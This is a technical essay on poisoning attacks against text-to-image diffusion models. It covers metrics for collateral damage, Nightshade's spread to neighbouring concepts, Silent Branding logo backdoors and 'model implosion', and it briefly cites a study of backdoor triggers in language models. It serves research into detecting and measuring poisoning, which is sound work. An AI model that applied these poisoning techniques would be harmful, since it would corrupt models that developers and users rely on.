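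Accuracy based on a threshold also can't distinguish a small decline in every picture from a severe decline in a few. The benign scores had a mean of 0.273 and a standard deviation of 0.0276. If they roughly follow a normal distribution, lowering every score by 0.01 would reduce the accuracy from about 91% to 84%. Making one picture in twelve unrecognisable and leaving the rest unchanged would reduce it by about the same amount. A plot of all the scores would show the difference.

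Another option is a classifier that must choose one label from a list. Shan and colleagues used CLIP to choose among 91 objects or 30 styles, and their unpoisoned models were right more than 92% of the time. The result depends on the list. Wang and colleagues used 65 labels, including "mare", "foal" and "mule", and on average the original model's pictures of related and unrelated concepts got the right label only 70% of the time. They therefore divided each concept's accuracy after erasure by its accuracy before:

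preservation = average over concepts of (accuracy of the altered model / accuracy of the original)

If the classifier recognises 60% of the original model's mule images and 45% of the altered model's, preservation for "mule" is 75%. Wang and colleagues compute preservation separately for related and unrelated concepts and call the difference the DamageGap. A small gap can mean that both groups are intact or that both are badly damaged. In one erasure of "horse", preservation was 15% for related concepts and 27% for unrelated ones, a gap of only 12 points.

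They also checked their classifier on 500 labelled pictures, and it classified 97% of them correctly. But it only had to tell horses, cats, dogs, bears and castles apart, which is easier than telling a donkey from a mule. Some pictures that Shan and colleagues counted as correct were also incoherent, such as one of a dog with six legs, so a correct label does not guarantee a good picture.

### Whether the picture is any good

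An aesthetic score estimates how attractive people would find a picture, based on the picture's CLIP vector. Ding and colleagues count a picture as good if it scores above 6.5. The score doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attractive picture of a chandelier passes even if the user asked for a bird. When they poisoned single concepts, only about 12% of the pictures generated for those concepts passed the CLIP test, but 92% passed the aesthetic test.

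Poisoning 100 concepts in Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the opposite result. About 85% of the pictures passed the CLIP test but only 29% passed the aesthetic test, and many were a single block of colour. A blank picture can pass the CLIP test, probably because the scores lie close together. An image with no content does not score zero, and it may land just above the threshold.

Ding and colleagues therefore also report "model utility", the share of pictures that pass both tests. For the poisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1, utility was 18%, so two-thirds of all its pictures passed only the CLIP test. For benign Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pass rates on the separate tests were 90.0% and 90.6%, and utility was 88.4%. Utility counts both the blank picture and the chandelier as failures, but it does not show which kind of failure increased, so an evaluator should report all three numbers. The scores used in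 the two tests also suit some pictures better than others. Ding and colleagues did not use them for small ImageNet pictures, because researchers had designed them around a different collection.

People can directly judge a picture's quality and how well it matches its prompt, but their answers depend on the question. Shan and colleagues asked 185 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how accurately the prompt described each of 20 pictures. A rater may give a high score on that question to a badly composed picture of a dog. Showing raters two pictures side by side is a better way to judge quality, especially if the pictures share a seed and neither label nor position reveals which model made which picture.

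### Comparing whole sets of pictures

FID, the distance between a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones, relies on an image classifier called Inception, which turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. FID then compares the two sets' averages, μ, and their covariance matrices, Σ, which describe how the numbers vary together:

FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½)

A lower score is better. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula is exact only if the numbers in both sets follow a normal distribution. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) showed with three statistical tests that they do not.

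They also compared FID, where lower is better, with human judgement. They showed people pairs of pictures made from the same seed, one from a full run of an image generator and one from a shortened run. People preferred the full run in 92.5% of 1,633 comparisons, but its FID was worse, at 21.4 against 18.4. In another test, they replaced a fifth of the pictures' compressed codes at random, which visibly distorted the pictures but improved FID from 21.4 to 18.0. FID also needs more than 20,000 pictures to give a stable value, so it is unsuitable for five pictures each of a few related concepts.

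*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) reports a more extreme failure of FID. Chen optimised 512 images of visual noise to match the average and covariance of real photographs. The noise images got an FID of 24.7, which is better (lower) than the 58.6 that 512 real photographs got.

An even more basic problem with using FID to measure spillover is that it does not measure whether images match their prompts. If a model started drawing cats for "dog" and equally good dogs for "cat", its FID over both prompts together would not change.

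Jayasumana and colleagues propose CMMD, which uses CLIP vectors and assumes no particular distribution. It depends on how similar pairs of pictures are:

CMMD = 1,000 · (E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y))

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 200)

Here x and x′ are the CLIP vectors of two pictures from one set, y and y′ are those of two pictures from the other, and E is the average over pairs. The similarity k is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for very different ones. CMMD is about zero if pictures resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own. It ranked the pictures correctly in both tests that FID failed, and it is stable with far fewer pictures.

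The kernel inception distance (KID) is an older alternative that also compares pairs and removes FID's bias in small samples, but *M3-Score* (2026) points out that it still relies on Inception. KID also gave the better score to the shortened generator. CMMD does not account for prompts unless the evaluator computes it separately for each concept. *M3-Score* also warns that CLIP was trained on natural images, which is a concern for specialised images such as X-rays.

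To measure spillover, pictures from the clean control can replace real photographs. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) similarly uses FID for each retained concept to measure how closely an edited model behaves like the original. Laria and colleagues used KID in this way and added a baseline, the distance between two sets of pictures that the original model made from different seeds, to show how much distance comes from the choice of seeds alone.

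Chen recommends a permutation test. The evaluator shuffles the labels "suspect" and "control" among the pictures many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the real ones. If the pictures are paired by seed, the evaluator should swap labels only within each pair. The test can rule out luck in sampling the pictures as the cause of a difference, but not ordinary variation between training runs, since two clean runs could also produce distinguishable pictures.

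### Measures of coarse features

None of the measures so far separates bad layout from bad detail. Laria and colleagues devised a colour drift index to measure changes in overall colour. They plotted the hue and saturation of every pixel in 1,000 pictures per prompt, then calculated how far one model's distribution would have to move to match the other's. They used the index mainly on harmless customisation and reported some first results on erasure. It leaves out brightness and position, so it would not change if a whole scene became darker or if an orange sky and a blue sea swapped positions.

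To compare layout, an evaluator could blur the two models' pictures from the same seed until only large shapes remain, then measure how much they differ. The evaluator could also use a program to estimate depth in both pictures and correlate the results, or detect the main objects and measure how much their outlines overlap. These are reasonable proposals, but they are not established measures of damage from poisoning or erasure. They need two clean controls because harmless training also changes layouts. If the suspect's layouts differ from the first control's no more than the second control's do, there is no sign of unusual change. If they differ more, people still have to judge whether the new layouts are worse.

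Damage in the early steps could also reduce variety, for example if every seed led to the same centred shape. The average difference between blurred images generated from one prompt would measure this. FID, KID and CMMD cannot show whether variety rose or fell, because swapping the two sets of images being compared does not change their values. Chen offers a signed measure that can, and it correctly detected the loss of variety that strong guidance causes. Using it on poisoned models is again a proposal.

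The most direct proposal is to split the denoising loss by timestep. The evaluator takes photographs of an untargeted concept that neither model trained on, adds the same noise for both models, and compares their errors at each timestep:

excess(t) = E ‖e − e_suspect(x_t, t, c)‖² − E ‖e − e_control(x_t, t, c)‖²

Excess error at high timesteps would suggest damage to the early denoising steps. Laria and colleagues' classifier uses the same kind of error but averages it over timesteps, so it cannot show which steps are damaged.

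Raw noise-prediction errors are not comparable across timesteps. The noising formula implies that the squared error in the model's guess of the clean image is its squared error in the noise times (1 − a_t) / a_t. This factor is about 0.11 at t = 100 and 12 at t = 500 in the schedule of Ho and colleagues, so the same error in the noise produces a squared image error about 100 times larger at t = 500. Plotting only raw losses could therefore hide damage at the noisier steps, which come early in generation. The test also uses noised photographs, so it does not measure how errors can build up during generation, when each step starts from the results of earlier steps.

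### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator generates 5 pictures for each concept and measures accuracy in the original model, the clean control and the suspect:

| Group | Concepts | Original | Control | Suspect | Control's drop | Suspect's drop | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 20 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 100 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
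| Far | 500 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The excess drop is the suspect model's drop in accuracy minus the control's, which equals the control's accuracy minus the suspect's because the original model's accuracy cancels out. Without the control, the evaluator would attribute the whole 0.03 drop in the far group to the poison, although harmless training accounts for 0.02 of it.

The far group has 500 × 5 = 2,500 pictures per model. At 90% accuracy, the sampling error of one model's score is

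√(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,500) = 0.006

The excess drop compares two models, which raises the error to about 0.009. This figure assumes that the pictures are independent, but the five pictures of each concept tend to succeed or fail together. A correlation of 0.5 between their results would multiply the error by √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, making it 0.016 for the far group, 0.04 for the middle group and 0.10 for the near group. Only the near group's excess drop would then be more than twice its error.

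The evaluator can avoid guessing the correlation by calculating the excess drop for each concept separately. The sampling error is then the standard deviation of these 500 numbers divided by √500. This error is often smaller because concepts that are hard for both models no longer add to it. Few near concepts exist, so the evaluator needs more pictures of each.

Scores also vary between training runs, in addition to sampling error. If several clean controls scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on the far group, a suspect model that scored 0.87 would be within the normal range. Ding and colleagues trained five models, each with a different poisoned concept, and the accuracy on 500 unpoisoned concepts varied by about 0.018 between them. Sampling alone would produce a variation of about 0.007 for 2,500 independent pictures. The rest may come from both the choice of poisoned concept and chance in training.

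The conjecture predicts only slight harm from a single attack, so an evaluator must be able to detect small drops. To detect a drop of 0.01 at three times the sampling error, the evaluator would need about 16,000 independent pictures from each model. More pictures would not reduce the variation between training runs, so the evaluator would also need several clean control models and, if possible, several poisoned models.

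## How far the damage from one poisoned concept reaches

Poisoning one word in an image model also damages pictures for words with similar meanings. The damage decreases as the meanings grow more distant, and Shan and colleagues found no measurable damage for most words. Ding and colleagues later recorded a loss of about seven percentage points on words they had not poisoned, though part of that loss may come from how they made the comparison.

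### Why about a hundred samples are enough

Even an enormous training set contains few images of any one concept, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a large public collection of captioned web images, over 92% of concepts are each associated with under 0.04% of the images. Poisoned images of one concept therefore compete mainly with the clean images of that concept and closely related concepts.

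The numbers are small when a developer trains an existing model further on 100,000 images, as Shan and colleagues did. A concept with a share of 0.04% has about 40 clean images in such a set. "Dog", at about 0.1%, has about 100. If an attacker adds 100 poisoned pairs, the poisoned share of the dog images is

100 / (100 + 100) = 50%

For the rarer concept, the poisoned share is 100 / (40 + 100), or 71%. Although the poison makes up only 0.1% of the whole training set in both cases, it has a large weight in the average that the model learns to predict for the concept's captions. This calculation leaves out what the model learned about dogs in its original training, which the new data has to override.

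The figure of 100 poisoned samples depends on the amount of clean data. Shan and colleagues found that the number needed rises linearly with the number of clean images related to the concept. If a developer trains on ten times as many clean dog pictures, an attacker should need roughly ten times as many poisoned samples.

In language models, the number of poisoned samples an attack needs can stay nearly constant as the clean training data grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made models of up to 13 billion parameters write garbled text after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Clean text probably almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not dilute the poison. Clean image captions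 often mention common concepts such as dogs, which may be why the number of samples needed to poison a concept does not stay constant.

### How Nightshade makes its poison consistent

Simply mislabelling images is an inefficient way to poison a concept. If an attacker puts dog captions on ordinary photographs of cats, the cats will differ in colour, pose and background, and some captions may mention a dog only in passing. Each image-caption pair then changes the weights partly in the intended direction and partly in a direction specific to that pair.

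A simplified calculation shows the cost of this variation. Let the intended part of each change have size 1 and the peculiar part have a random direction and size s. Averaging over m pairs leaves the intended part at 1 but shrinks the random part to s / √m. To get the random part down to one half, the attacker needs

m = 4s²

That is 900 pairs when s = 15 and 100 when s = 5. These values of s are invented, and real training is more complicated than averaging, but the calculation shows why more uniform poison can work with far fewer samples.

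Nightshade reduces the variation in both captions and images. Shan and colleagues choose captions that are clearly about the poisoned concept. For the destination concept, they use pictures generated by a diffusion model, which tend to be more typical of their subject than web photographs. They make clean-label poison by altering real photographs of the poisoned concept so that their encoded features match those of the generated pictures.

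Shan and colleagues released Nightshade, a poisoning attack, in 2023 and published it at a security conference in 2024. They attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 styles) in four models: a small latent diffusion model they trained from scratch, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd. About 100 Nightshade samples were enough to corrupt a concept, while plain mislabelling took 500 to 1,000. Filtering tools such as *LightShed* can identify the altered photographs and remove the changes.

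### Which neighbouring concepts fail

To measure bleed-through, Shan and colleagues poisoned concepts in Stable Diffusion XL and prompted the model for other concepts at different distances in CLIP's text space. The percentages are the average share of pictures that failed to show the prompted concept, according to a classifier based on CLIP:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poison samples | 200 poison samples | 300 poison samples |
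|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the poisoned concept) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 100 poison samples, the five nearest concepts fail almost as often as the poisoned one. The 52 concepts at distances of 6 to 9 fail much less often, but there are so many of them that they account for nearly half of the failures among the 70 nearest neighbours. Adding more poison samples mostly affects these 52 concepts, and tripling the number raises their failure rate from 22% to 55%.

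The 5% rate for the 1,929 farthest concepts is not evidence of general harm, because clean models already failed on up to 8% of pictures in the tests of Shan and colleagues. This comparison is rough, since the 8% comes from the 121 concepts they attacked. But if poisoning one concept noticeably damaged every prompt, the rate should rise clearly as the attacker adds poison, and it rose by only one percentage point when the dose tripled.

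This test could still miss a slight loss of quality, because the classifier can accept a badly drawn picture. The table is therefore evidence against frequent outright failures on distant concepts, but it provides little evidence about whether every picture gets slightly worse, as Shan and colleagues conjectured for artwork.

In the paper's example images, a model poisoned with 200 samples for "fantasy art" also produced the wrong style when prompted for a painting by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, although the prompt did not contain the poisoned phrase. Images in unrelated styles, such as Van Gogh's, showed no obvious damage. The claim that poisoning fantasy art will slightly degrade "all artwork" therefore remains a conjecture, and these examples suggest that any such effect is small.

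The gradient in the table could come from damage spreading through similar word vectors, from damage to coarse features such as size, outline and posture, or from both. A wolf resembles a dog in both meaning and appearance, so distance in text space can't separate the two explanations.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, used a much harsher attack and also found that the damage was greater for prompts closer in meaning to the poisoned one. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on between 5 and 50 hateful memes, all with a caption such as "a photo of a cat", and repeated the set 40 times. Twenty memes were enough to make the poisoned prompt produce them in every case, and five were enough in some. Other prompts began to produce the memes as well.

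The researchers then tried to hide the attack by including clean training pairs for one related prompt. This repaired that prompt and some others close to it, presumably because the effect of clean data spreads the same way the damage does. For one meme, FID rose 82% less than with the basic attack.

The increase in FID is weaker evidence of general harm. Wu and colleagues calculated it from 2,000 pictures, a tenth of the number needed for a stable value, and used the original model as their reference. Forty passes over a tiny set of harmless pictures might also have worsened the score. Their attacker also controls the whole fine-tuning process, whereas Nightshade only adds images to someone else's dataset.

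### The seven-point gap on 500 other concepts

Ding and colleagues tested single-concept poisoning more directly. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 five times, each time with a different poisoned concept that made up 1% of the training data. They then prompted each model for the same 500 unpoisoned nouns and scored the pictures with their usual CLIP and aesthetic thresholds:

| | Accuracy | Aesthetic pass rate |
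|---|---|---|
| Poisoned concept | 0.116 ± 0.032 | 0.920 ± 0.107 |
| 500 other concepts | 0.832 ± 0.018 | 0.887 ± 0.028 |
| Benign model | 0.90 | 0.906 |

Ding and colleagues describe the influence on other concepts as minimal, and one of their illustrations fits that description. After they poisoned "fish", the model still drew a recognisable bird, and its cross-attention map for "bird" still showed a bird's outline.

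But accuracy on the 500 other concepts is 0.068 lower than the benign model's, so about one more picture in every 15 falls below the threshold. Whether this gap is real matters because the conjecture predicts a slight general loss of roughly this kind.

Part of the gap between the benign and poisoned models may come from the test sets. The benign figure covers 1,000 nouns, while the poisoned figure covers only 500 of them, apparently the rarer half, ranked 501 to 1,000 by how often they occur in captions. If the benign model is worse at rarer nouns, some of the gap existed before anyone added poison. For the test sets to explain the whole gap, the benign model would have to score 0.832 on the rarer half and 0.968 on the more common half, since the two must average 0.90. That is a large difference between two groups of common words, so I doubt the test sets explain the whole gap.

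The benign model also has no stated spread. Suppose that clean training runs vary as much as the five poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of 0.018. The difference between one clean run and the average of five poisoned runs would then have a standard deviation of

0.018 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.020

The gap is about 3.4 times the variation between runs, but five runs give only a rough estimate of that variation. Allowing for this uncertainty, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 40 comparisons. Luck in training is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but ruling it out would require several clean runs. The amount of training may also have differed. Ding and colleagues used 20,000 training pairs for the fish and bird illustration, whereas the benign model in their main results had 50,000.

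Bleed-through to near neighbours can explain only a small part of the gap. In the Nightshade table, 70 of about 2,000 concepts lie within a distance of 9. If the 500 nouns contain the same proportion of neighbours, and these fail at the rates for 200 samples, average accuracy falls by only about 1.5 percentage points. This estimate is approximate because it applies failure rates from one model and scoring method to another. Still, the remaining gap of about five points must come from the test sets, differences in training or a loss on distant concepts.

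If the loss is real, it affects how well pictures match their prompts more than how attractive they are. The aesthetic pass rate is only 0.019 below the benign model's, a difference within the spread between the poisoned models. A drop of about 0.01 in every CLIP score would produce the accuracy gap.

Ding and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little harm. When 1% of the training pairs are mismatched, the average mismatch between captions and images barely changes, so the data as a whole is about as easy to learn as before. But the average would also barely change if the poison seriously damaged a few neighbouring concepts, so it can't be used to determine how far the damage reaches. Scoring the benign model on the same 500 nouns and reporting results by distance from the poisoned concept would help more, and would require no new poisoned models. Poisoning many concepts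 at once causes much larger losses, but that is a separate matter.

### Poison designed to spread

An attacker who wants to affect many prompts can put the same visual pattern under many different captions. Jang, Choi and colleagues did this with logos in *Silent Branding Attack* (CVPR 2025). They placed a logo where it looked natural in each training picture, such as on a bag or a shirt, and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on these pictures added the logo to images it generated, although the prompts did not mention it.

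The difference from Nightshade comes from how diffusion models learn. When pictures of cats appear only under dog captions, the word "dog" predicts cats, and the model can learn to draw cats for that word. When a logo appears under captions about forests, kitchens and portraits, no one word predicts it, so the model learns that pictures in general contain the logo. In a preliminary test, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of a toy with captions that never described the toy. The toy then appeared in every generated picture they show, including one of a campfire.

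Spreading a pattern this way takes far more poison than attacking one word. Jang and colleagues measured how often the logo appeared in pictures from Stable Diffusion XL after training on a set of Midjourney images. They compared ordinary captions with a version that put the logo only into images associated with the word "backpack":

| Share of training images with the logo | No trigger word | "Backpack" as trigger |
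|---|---|---|
| 1% | not reported | 8.5% |
| 5% | not reported | 48.5% |
| 10% | not reported | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not reported |
| 100% | 45.0% | not reported |

Poisoning 5% of the images with a trigger word worked about as well as poisoning all of them without one. An appendix to *Silent Branding Attack* connects this to concept sparsity, since few clean images have any particular word in their captions to counteract the poison. This may also explain why Nightshade's damage stays mostly local. When a caption word reliably accompanies the poison, the attack is stronger for that word and training is less likely to change the model's other images.

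The logos did little harm to the rest of the picture by the available measures. The average CLIP score was 0.313 after training on the poisoned images and 0.314 after training on the originals. On a set of tarot cards, similarity to the intended style fell from 0.880 to 0.872. But both scores compare whole pictures, so a small logo on a backpack would hardly change them, and an evaluator who relied on them could miss logos that appear in nearly half of all pictures.

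The attack can also pass from one model to the next. Jang and colleagues trained new models on pictures generated by the poisoned ones. In four trials, the logo appeared in 51%, 48%, 43% and 18% of the original models' pictures, and in 43%, 41%, 35% and 7% of the new models' pictures.

Silent Branding shows that a change can spread across unrelated prompts without damaging coarse features. The added logo is a small detail, and the pictures around it kept their usual layout. The attackers targeted all prompts from the start, so this spread is not evidence that poisoning one concept accidentally harms others.

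A later attack hides the pattern even from people who inspect the pictures. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text-to-image model so that its pictures contained logos too faint to notice. When users edited these pictures with a second, unaltered model, a visible logo appeared in 32.2% of the results on average. Here too, the effect was stronger for related concepts. In a separate test, they put a faint Mercedes-Benz logo directly into generated pictures and had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit them. The logo became visible in 45% of cases when the edit added a car, but in only 4% when it added a bag.

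### Evidence from transformer models

The measurements of spillover from a single concept come from older models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 date from 2022, and Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd from 2023. None of them uses the transformer design of most current systems. Jang and colleagues did include FLUX, a transformer model from 2024, in their tests of the logo attack without trigger words:

| Model | Midjourney images | Tarot cards |
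|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.6% | 44.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| FLUX | 23.9% | 33.9% |

FLUX had the lowest rate on both sets, but Jang and colleagues warn against direct comparison because the models differ in architecture and resolution. On the tarot cards, the first logo appeared after about 77 passes through the training data for FLUX, compared with 28 for Stable Diffusion XL. FLUX's newer design did not prevent the attack. These tests measured only how often the logo appeared, so they do not show whether poisoning "dog" in FLUX would also damage "wolf".

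The overlap measurements by Wang and colleagues don't show whether FLUX would have more or less bleed-through. The lack of overlap in its text space suggests less, but the almost full overlap inside the network suggests more. An evaluator would have to poison a test copy and measure the neighbouring concepts to find out which ones fail.

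## What happens when many concepts are poisoned at once

An image model can be poisoned on a few concepts without failing in general. Shan and colleagues attacked one copy of Stable Diffusion XL twice, so that "dog" produced cats and "fantasy art" produced impressionist pictures. A prompt with both phrases gave a cat in a roughly impressionist style. But when they poisoned hundreds of concepts, the model failed on prompts in general, including those no attack had targeted. Ding and colleagues call this "model implosion".

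Shan and colleagues conjectured that damage to coarse features causes this failure, but two simpler causes could also explain it. Hundreds of attacks add a lot of bad data to the training set. Each attack also affects related concepts, and these effects overlap until few concepts are far from all of the poisoned ones.

### The decline of Stable Diffusion XL

Shan and colleagues picked nouns at random from the training data and added 100 poisoned images for each. After the extra training, they generated 20,000 pictures from ordinary photo captions and calculated the average CLIP score (higher is better) and the FID (lower is better). The shares in this table assume 100,000 clean images:

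| Model | Poisoned images | Share of the new training data | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned concepts | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 poisoned concepts | 10,000 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 poisoned concepts | 25,000 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 poisoned concepts | 50,000 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017 | | | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | | | 0.20 | 49.4 |

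With 250 poisoned concepts, the model scored worse than a generator several years older. With 500, both scores had moved more than nine tenths of the way from the clean model's scores to those of random noise. Example pictures for "a person", "a painting" and "seashell", none of which had been attacked, were noticeably worse at 250 poisoned concepts and looked like noise at 500 to 1,000.

The decline was steepest at the start, unlike the sudden collapse that the word "implosion" suggests. The first 100 poisoned concepts lowered the CLIP score by 0.06, the next 150 by 0.03, and the last 250 by 0.03. These numbers show no sign of a level of poisoning below which the rest of the model stays intact.

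The attack on each concept is small, but together the attacks are not. For 250 concepts, the poisoned share of the new training data is

250 × 100 / (100,000 + 250 × 100) = 20%

The share of poisoned images may have been even higher. Shan and colleagues report 100,000 clean images in their main text but 50,000 in an appendix. With 50,000, the share would be a third for 250 concepts and half for 500. The number of poisoned images also rises with the number of poisoned concepts in this series. Without a run that adds 25,000 poisoned images of a single concept, we can't tell which of the two causes the damage.

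Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a million images. It took 500 poisoned concepts, with 100 poisoned images each, to cause similar damage. Those images made up 4.8% of the training data. A smaller share may have been enough because this model had no earlier training on clean images to offset the poison.

If the same shares applied to a training set with 500 million clean images, reaching 4.8% would require 25 million poisoned images, and reaching 20% would require 125 million. Shan and colleagues counted 250,000 downloads of their Nightshade app in its first five days. If each copy produced 100 poisoned images and a developer collected all of them, there would be just enough to reach 4.8%. Implosion is therefore a more realistic danger for a small update to an existing model than for a large model trained from scratch.

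### Concepts that nobody attacked

Ding and colleagues measured poisoned and untargeted concepts separately. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with only 40 poisoned pairs for each attacked concept, and tested it on 1,000 common nouns. The total stayed at 50,000, so the poison replaced clean pairs. Accuracy is again the share of pictures whose CLIP score passes their threshold:

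| Poison | Poisoned concepts | Share of the training data | Accuracy, untargeted concepts | Accuracy, poisoned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.900 | |
| Dirty-label | 100 | 8% | 0.656 | 0.638 |
| Dirty-label | 250 | 20% | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Dirty-label | 500 | 40% | 0.340 | 0.374 |
| Clean-label | 100 | 8% | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Clean-label | 250 | 20% | 0.625 | 0.604 |
| Clean-label | 500 | 40% | 0.548 | 0.584 |

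When many concepts were poisoned at once, untargeted concepts degraded about as much as poisoned ones. An attack on a single concept, by contrast, harms that concept far more than the average untargeted one. At the lowest dose, 40 samples per concept, the model still drew a passable picture for almost two thirds of the prompts about poisoned concepts, so the attacks mostly did general harm rather than redirecting the words they targeted.

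After clean-label poisoning of 100 concepts, those concepts even did better than the rest. One possible reason is that Ding and colleagues chose them from the 500 most frequent nouns, which the model may have drawn more reliably before the poisoning.

Poisoning rarer words did nearly as much general harm as poisoning common ones. Ding and colleagues also poisoned 500 nouns ranked between 1,501 and 2,000 in frequency, then tested this model and the one with poisoned common words on the same 500 untargeted nouns. Model utility (both tests passed) was 0.392 for the model with poisoned rarer words and 0.375 for the other.

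The second figure doesn't fit the table above, where accuracy on untargeted concepts was 0.340 in what appears to be the same condition. Utility cannot exceed accuracy on the same pictures, so the two numbers probably come from different training runs or different sets of pictures. Gaps of a few percentage points in these results therefore mean little.

### Other models and other data

Ding and colleagues repeated the dirty-label attack on three more models. Each cell gives accuracy on untargeted concepts, followed by utility on all concepts:

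| Model | No poison | 100 concepts | 250 concepts | 500 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.18 | 0.83 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.38 |
| Trained from scratch | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.52 / 0.48 |

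All four models declined, but in different ways. Stable Diffusion 2.1 lost most of its utility at the first level of poisoning because it began to draw blocks of plain colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that the decoder is responsible. The decoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL were trained on higher-quality images, and they may be unable to turn the ill-defined latents from a damaged denoising network into coherent images. If so, damage to the denoising network that looks mild in one model can look total in another because their decoders differ.

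The model trained from scratch hardly changed when the number of poisoned concepts rose from 250 to 500. The number of poisoned samples in its training data is uncertain. Ding and colleagues mention 40 per concept in a set of 150,000 pairs, which would mean that 13% of the pairs were poisoned at 500 concepts. But they also say the poison ratio was the same as in fine-tuning, which would require 120 samples per concept. The mismatch they measured in the training data is consistent with the higher number.

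Two collections with fixed classes gave opposite results. For ImageNet, Ding and colleagues trained a clean model on 1,000 classes and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 pairs from 100 of them, 50 pairs per class. In a poisoned class, all 50 were wrong. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of tiny photographs, they trained from scratch and added 3,000 mislabelled pairs to the 5,000 correct ones in each poisoned class. A classifier then checked whether the pictures showed the right class:

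| Data | Poisoned classes | Share of the training data | Accuracy, untargeted classes | Accuracy, poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0 | 0% | 0.735 | |
| ImageNet | 10 | 10% | 0.724 | 0.013 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 50% | 0.567 | 0.002 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 100% | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0% | 0.964 | |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 11% | 0.620 | 0.803 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 19% | 0.679 | 0.471 |
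| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 26% | 0.680 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 32% | 0.874 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 38% | | 0.434 |

The ImageNet model imploded only under an extreme dose, with 100 classes poisoned and every pair in the update wrong. The update contained no pairs from the other 900 classes, yet accuracy on them fell from 0.735 to 0.190. This is strong evidence that bad training on some classes can severely reduce accuracy on others.

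Ding and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 models do not implode, because poisoning more classes does not degrade the untargeted ones further. They suggest that ten classes with one-word captions are simple enough for the network to learn, even with the poisoned data. But poisoning the first two classes already caused a large drop in accuracy on the other eight, from 0.964 to 0.620.

The untargeted classes' apparent recovery to 0.874 when eight classes are poisoned is doubtful. With the eight poisoned classes at 0.414 and the two untargeted classes at 0.874, the average for all ten would be 0.506, but Ding and colleagues report 0.452. If the overall figure and the figure for poisoned classes are right, the two untargeted classes scored about 0.60, much like the rows above.

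Similar shares of poisoned data did very different amounts of harm to untargeted concepts. With about 10% of the data poisoned, scores on those concepts fell by one percentage point for ImageNet and 34 for CIFAR-10. With 8% poisoned, they fell by about 24 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The harm also did not consistently rise or fall with the number of poisoned concepts, which was 10 for ImageNet, 2 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The experiments differ in model, length of training and scoring too, so they cannot isolate a cause, but they do rule out a simple rule such as "a tenth of the data is enough".

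### Alignment Difficulty

Ding and colleagues tried to explain implosion by treating training as a matching problem. They use two graphs, one with a node for every caption and one with a node for every image. The edges in each graph show how similar its nodes are. Training has to match captions to images, and the training pairs are examples of correct matches. The actual model matches text to images through cross-attention at many layers and noise levels, which the theory reduces to a single mapping.

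Their measure, Alignment Difficulty (AD), is meant to estimate how hard a set of N training pairs is to match. Let x_i be the image and y_i the caption of pair i:

AD = α · (1/N) · Σ_i D(x_i, y_i) + (1 − α) · (1/N²) · Σ_i Σ_k |D_img(x_i, x_k) − D_txt(y_i, y_k)|

The first sum is the feature term. D is the distance between an image and its own caption, so mislabelled pairs raise it. The second sum is the structure term, which compares the distance between two images with the distance between their captions, for every two image-caption pairs. It rises when similar captions have dissimilar images, or the reverse. All distances run from 0 to 1. Ding and colleagues measure them with CLIP vectors and set α to 0.8, so the feature term has four times the weight of the structure term.

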